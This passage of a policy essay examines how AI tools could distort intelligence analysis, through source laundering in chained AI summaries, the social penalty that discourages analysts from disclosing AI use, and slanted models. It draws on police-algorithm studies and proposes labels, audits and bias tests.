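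Researchers in the Netherlands observed a more extreme case, in which people relied on the machine's authority but discarded all of its answers. The Dutch police had built the Crime Anticipation System, which used 47 variables to predict where and when burglaries and other common crimes would happen. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg et al., 2022) followed its use for 31 months, with 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. At the station they studied, a small group of intelligence officers had the job of passing the predictions to police managers.

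At first the officers copied every prediction into a list, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times. Managers complained that the list was too long and gave no reasons. The officers asked the data scientists why a square on the map turned red, but the data scientists gave them an overview of the variables, which did not explain any particular prediction. So the officers searched police records for plausible causes and deleted predictions that made no sense to them. They cut the list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two. The managers liked this version and began inviting the officers to their meetings.

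In the last stage the officers stopped relying on the system. They had the local computer staff build a simpler tool that showed past crime patterns but made no predictions, and they drew their own conclusions from it. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," one said of the system. They gave managers a single slide with brief advice and no source. The head of their department said they should keep these choices away from the managers, who just needed a clear recommendation. The managers never noticed the switch, and one still credited the system with giving police work direction.

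The officers were not pushing a political line, and the managers had encouraged this by wanting short advice and ignoring explanations. Nobody scored the officers against the system, so nobody knows whether the advice got worse. The clearer harm is to the evaluation of the tool. While the officers were still reworking its predictions, the station won an award for cutting burglaries by 47% in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. The officers may have deserved some of that credit, and some of the fall may have had other causes, so a manager deciding whether to buy the next system would have learned little from this one.

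Police scores in Los Angeles had human choices built into them. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) draws on two and a half years of interviews and observations with 75 people, mostly in the city's police department. One division ranked residents by points. A violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation each added five points, and every contact with the police added one. Officers paid more attention to people with high scores, which led to more contacts and higher scores. A man on parole with a violent record started at ten points, and ten stops for minor offenses such as jaywalking would raise his score to 20 without any new crime of the kind the system was meant to predict.

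An officer's decision to stop him therefore later became a number that seemed to justify stopping him again. One captain described it as "just math." Brayne also explains that police can take a hunch too weak to justify a warrant and back it up afterward with data they already hold. An analyst could do the same by deciding that X's government will fall, asking an AI tool for every report that supports this, and presenting those reports as the reason for her view.

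### From police stations to intelligence agencies

The Dutch study is probably the better guide to national intelligence, where specialists also stand between the engineers who build a model and busy readers who want a short answer. The intelligence officers in the study gained influence partly because nobody on either side could check their work, and an analyst with sole access to a forecasting tool would be in a similar position.

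But an American assessment goes through more hands than a slide at a Dutch police station, and managers and other agencies can ask where a figure came from. The Dutch officers replaced the predictions largely because the system gave no reasons. Today's chatbots will give a reason for anything, so analysts are less likely to discard a chatbot's answer and more likely to copy it.

The Los Angeles points came from a fixed formula that anyone in the department could add up, and they rated people the police might meet the next day. A language model's forecast about a foreign government has no such formula to inspect. But here too, a record of official attention can probably turn into evidence. If a government appears in more reports because a senior official keeps asking about it, a tool that counts reports may rate it as increasingly unstable.

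### One source that looks like several

A single report can also come to look like independent confirmation without anyone intending it. With AI summaries at each stage, it might happen like this:

1. The NSA intercepts a call in which a colonel says that X's army will not back the prime minister. The collector notes that this colonel often boasts.
2. An AI tool summarizes the day's intercepts and writes that "a senior officer doubts the army's loyalty."
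3. An analyst at another agency uses an AI summary of that summary in a daily item, which refers to "military sources."
4. A tool at the embassy folds the daily item into a cable about "growing doubts in the armed forces."
5. Six weeks later, the analyst on X asks her own tool what evidence there is that the army is disloyal. It returns the intercept summary, the daily item and the cable.

She now has three documents from three organizations that agree. Their wording differs, so a search for duplicate text would not link them. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but a tool rewords the report each time and can produce more summaries in a day than an office could write in a month.

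The warning that the colonel boasts may have disappeared in one of the three summaries. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping it, an analyst who reads only the cable has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing it.

Brayne found a similar case in Los Angeles, where a detective could see how many times other people had searched for a name in a national system. The detective thought the police would not look someone up often unless that person was doing something wrong. But if four detectives search for a man because of the same bad tip, the system shows four searches, and a fifth detective who reasons this way will take them as four reasons for suspicion when there is only one.

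The remedy is to count original sources instead of documents. Every summary could carry the serial number of the report it came from, so the tool could show the analyst that three documents share one original source, even when she lacks permission to see it. This fails when someone pastes a paragraph into an email without the number, or when the agency that collected the report will not let other agencies' systems read its serial numbers.

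### What people lose by admitting they used AI

Analysts could prevent the first kind of laundering by reporting what the tool contributed, but experiments in other workplaces suggest why they might not. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded, when it was voluntary or mandatory, and when people already knew about the AI use.

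In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann analyzed people's written reactions to AI use, then ran and repeated an experiment with invented scenarios. Disclosing AI use made people's way of working seem unusual, their commitment to the job weaker, and their work less authentically their own. An analyst has reason to fear each of these reactions, particularly the last, because policymakers are supposed to get her judgment.

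Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think less of their competence and motivation, and observers did. According to the team's 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, participants expected to look lazier if they got help from AI than from another source, and observers judged AI users more harshly than people who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI were less likely to hire people who did. If that holds in intelligence agencies, the penalty for an analyst who uses AI may depend on whether her manager uses it too.

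The penalty also appears when the work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers rate the same computer code but gave them different accounts of how the engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people were criticized far less for using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code, than for social tasks. The two findings are compatible if the penalty for practical tasks is smaller but not zero. Analysts would then be penalized less for declaring a machine translation than for declaring a machine-drafted judgment.

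These studies measure what people think of AI users, while Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured how AI users respond to those opinions. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers for a 30-minute job sorting images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would review anonymous profiles, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

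| | AI use private | AI use visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but did not get more of them right. They switched on 4.3 fewer questions per hundred and got 2.7 fewer right, so roughly five of every eight switches they avoided would have given them a correct answer. They knew that the job rewarded only accuracy. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their good records did not help.

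Their fear was reasonable. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, the workers penalized a partner slightly more for three additional switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on how accurate the partner would be. Other results suggest that workers feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgment. An analyst would find that awkward to admit, since the agency employs her for her judgment.

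None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts, and many participants judged strangers in invented situations. Using AI could look modern at an agency whose director complains about slowness. The transparency researchers, writing for the University of Arizona, say it's unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and reliable. They also found that trust seems to fall more when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it.

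### When does hiding pay?

An invented example shows how the penalties for disclosure and exposure work together. Suppose an analyst earns 10 points of credit for a good paragraph with no label and 6 if she labels it as AI-drafted. If she hides the AI's part and someone finds out, she loses 20 points. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding is worth 10 − 20*p* points on average.

| Chance of exposure | Hiding | Disclosing | Better for the analyst |
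| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9 | 6 | Hide |
| 20% | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 30% | 4 | 6 | Disclose |

If nobody checks, an analyst might expect roughly a 5% chance of being caught hiding an AI tool's role in a judgment, and at that chance she does better to hide it. If the agency keeps logs of what analysts ask the tool and compares them with published drafts, the chance might rise to 30%, and she does better to disclose it.

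This sum leaves out that logs preserve past AI use, so one discovery can expose earlier cases. Suppose she hides AI use in 20 paragraphs, each with a 5% chance of exposure. If she is penalized only for the paragraphs exposed, hiding all 20 is worth 180 points and disclosing them is worth 120. But suppose one discovery leads the agency to search her whole log and penalize her 400 points for all 20. The chance of at least one discovery is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the expected penalty is about 257 points and hiding is worth −57. Such a search is plausible, since a review of a decade of finished reports led the CIA to retract or revise 19 of them.

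The agency can also reduce the penalty for disclosure. If managers gave a labeled paragraph 9 points instead of 6, analysts would expect to score higher by disclosing whenever the chance of exposure was above 5%. Managers could justify the extra points as a reward for checking the tool's work, for example when an analyst notes that she traced its main claim to the source and lowered the probability.

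If the agency relies on detection alone, analysts may use the tool less, as Almog's workers did. Suppose a paragraph written without AI also earns 10 but takes so much longer that it is worth only 5 to the analyst. She will disclose using AI as long as a labeled paragraph earns 6. If suspicious managers cut that to 4 and the chance of exposure is 30%, she does best to stop using the tool. The agency then gets honest drafts, but they are less accurate if the tool was good.

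### What a label can tell the reader

Labeling is easiest when a machine made the whole product. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels some of its automated products, so a reader who sees the label on a count of vehicles outside a palace knows that a person may not have checked the count. Most written analysis will combine human and machine work, and "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a corrected comma to a forecast copied whole. Even "AI-generated" is vague, since press accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report don't make clear whether an officer read it before release.

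If a word processor's AI corrects every draft, every draft will need the "AI-assisted" label, and readers will stop noticing it. An agency could avoid this by labeling only AI contributions to judgments, not help with wording. For the forecast on X, a useful note might read "The approved model estimated 70%. The analyst's own estimate, recorded first, was 50%." Unlike the general label, this note shows how much the model changed the answer.

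Labels can also lead readers to discount sound work. Acar's reviewers marked engineers down when their code was labeled as AI-assisted, even though the code was identical, and an official could also dismiss an accurate warning because a machine drafted it. In the Turing Institute's exercise, senior British officials gave AI findings extra scrutiny. That is useful when a tool is untested, but it wastes time and may lose a good warning when the tool has a better record than the office.

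The amount of detail in a label may matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how much news articles should reveal about AI's part in writing them. Not every disclosure lowered trust, but the results suggest a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article. Officials with a staff differ from news readers, but agencies could run a similar test on their own readers before choosing a format.

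The public American rules leave much of this to the analyst. The 2015 text of Directive 203 has no separate requirement for AI, although its rule on describing sources, data and methods surely covers a model that supplied the probability. An analyst who copies a 70% estimate without mentioning the model arguably breaks that rule. But she could argue that the tool was only a drafting aid and the judgment was hers, and the directive does not settle the question. Just Security argues that agencies should evaluate and validate AI results as they do any other intelligence source, which would imply citing them the same way.

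### Logs, audits and five proposals

The National Intelligence University professor who warned that AI may cut junior analysts off from their mentors also recommends changes for the agencies. They should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts. They should enforce dissent, devil's advocacy and other methods that keep human thinking central, and use several models alongside human judgment so that analysts do not all converge on one answer. They should also train analysts in AI's limits, keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review mistakes that resulted from AI-derived judgments.

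Separating the contributions would help most with drafts that analysts sign as their own. It would help less when someone presents a preference as a machine's finding, because an accurate description of the chosen prompt leaves out the nine discarded runs, which only a complete log would show. Using several models guards against one model's errors, but it also gives someone with a preference more answers to choose from. Several models would not have helped with the boastful colonel, since they would all have read the same three documents.

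A devil's advocate who had to argue that X's army is loyal might trace the contrary evidence back to that one call. If the advocate asks an AI tool to write the case, the result may be a fluent dissent without anyone having traced the evidence. Training would help analysts recognize such problems, but they would still lose credit when they admit using AI.

The audit proposal is the strongest, but auditors should also check assessments at random. Reviewing only the judgments that led to mistakes would miss every hidden AI forecast that came true, and it would teach analysts that hiding AI use is safe when the forecast is right. If one assessment in ten contains an undeclared AI judgment, a random sample of 30 will include at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditors would compare the log with the published text, reconstruct how many times the analyst ran the question, and trace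 the key evidence back to its original reports.

Logs will not record every use of AI. An analyst can ask a commercial chatbot about a topic at home, without mentioning any secrets, and use the answer at work from memory. People also resist being recorded. Brayne noticed a Los Angeles officer typing in his location by hand, although every patrol unit had a device that could report its position every five seconds. The devices were switched off because the officers' union representatives objected.

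Almog's results are another reason to keep the logs away from whoever decides on promotions. Separate auditors could read them, and managers would see only the analyst's declared use and the audit's findings. This would work only if analysts believed the separation was real, and one leaked log would probably convince them that it wasn't.

### Can a rule stop a slanted model?

A preference can also enter through the model's training or standing instructions, before any analyst types a question. Logs of individual questions would show nothing unusual, because every user would get the same slant.

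An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 addresses part of this. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can easily see them. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, which would include many of the tools intelligence analysts use.

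The rule concerns developers, so it does little about an official who writes a leading question or runs the model several times and keeps the most convenient answer. It also leaves open who decides what is neutral. An administration that regards an unwelcome forecast as partisan could demand changes to the model in the name of neutrality. Directive 203's objectivity requirement is more relevant because it applies to the analysis itself, whichever model drafted it, but a manager cannot detect a slant by reading one assessment.

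Testing can reveal a bias in the model that analysts can't detect by reading its output. An agency could give the model two invented files that are identical except that one country's leader is a friend of the United States and the other's is an adversary. If the model gives the friend's government a 10% chance of falling and the adversary's 35%, someone should have to explain the gap. Some of it may be justified, since Washington's support can keep a government in power. The testers could specify the same level of American support in both files and see whether the gap remains. They would need to repeat the test after every update, and someone outside the office that chose the model should write the files.
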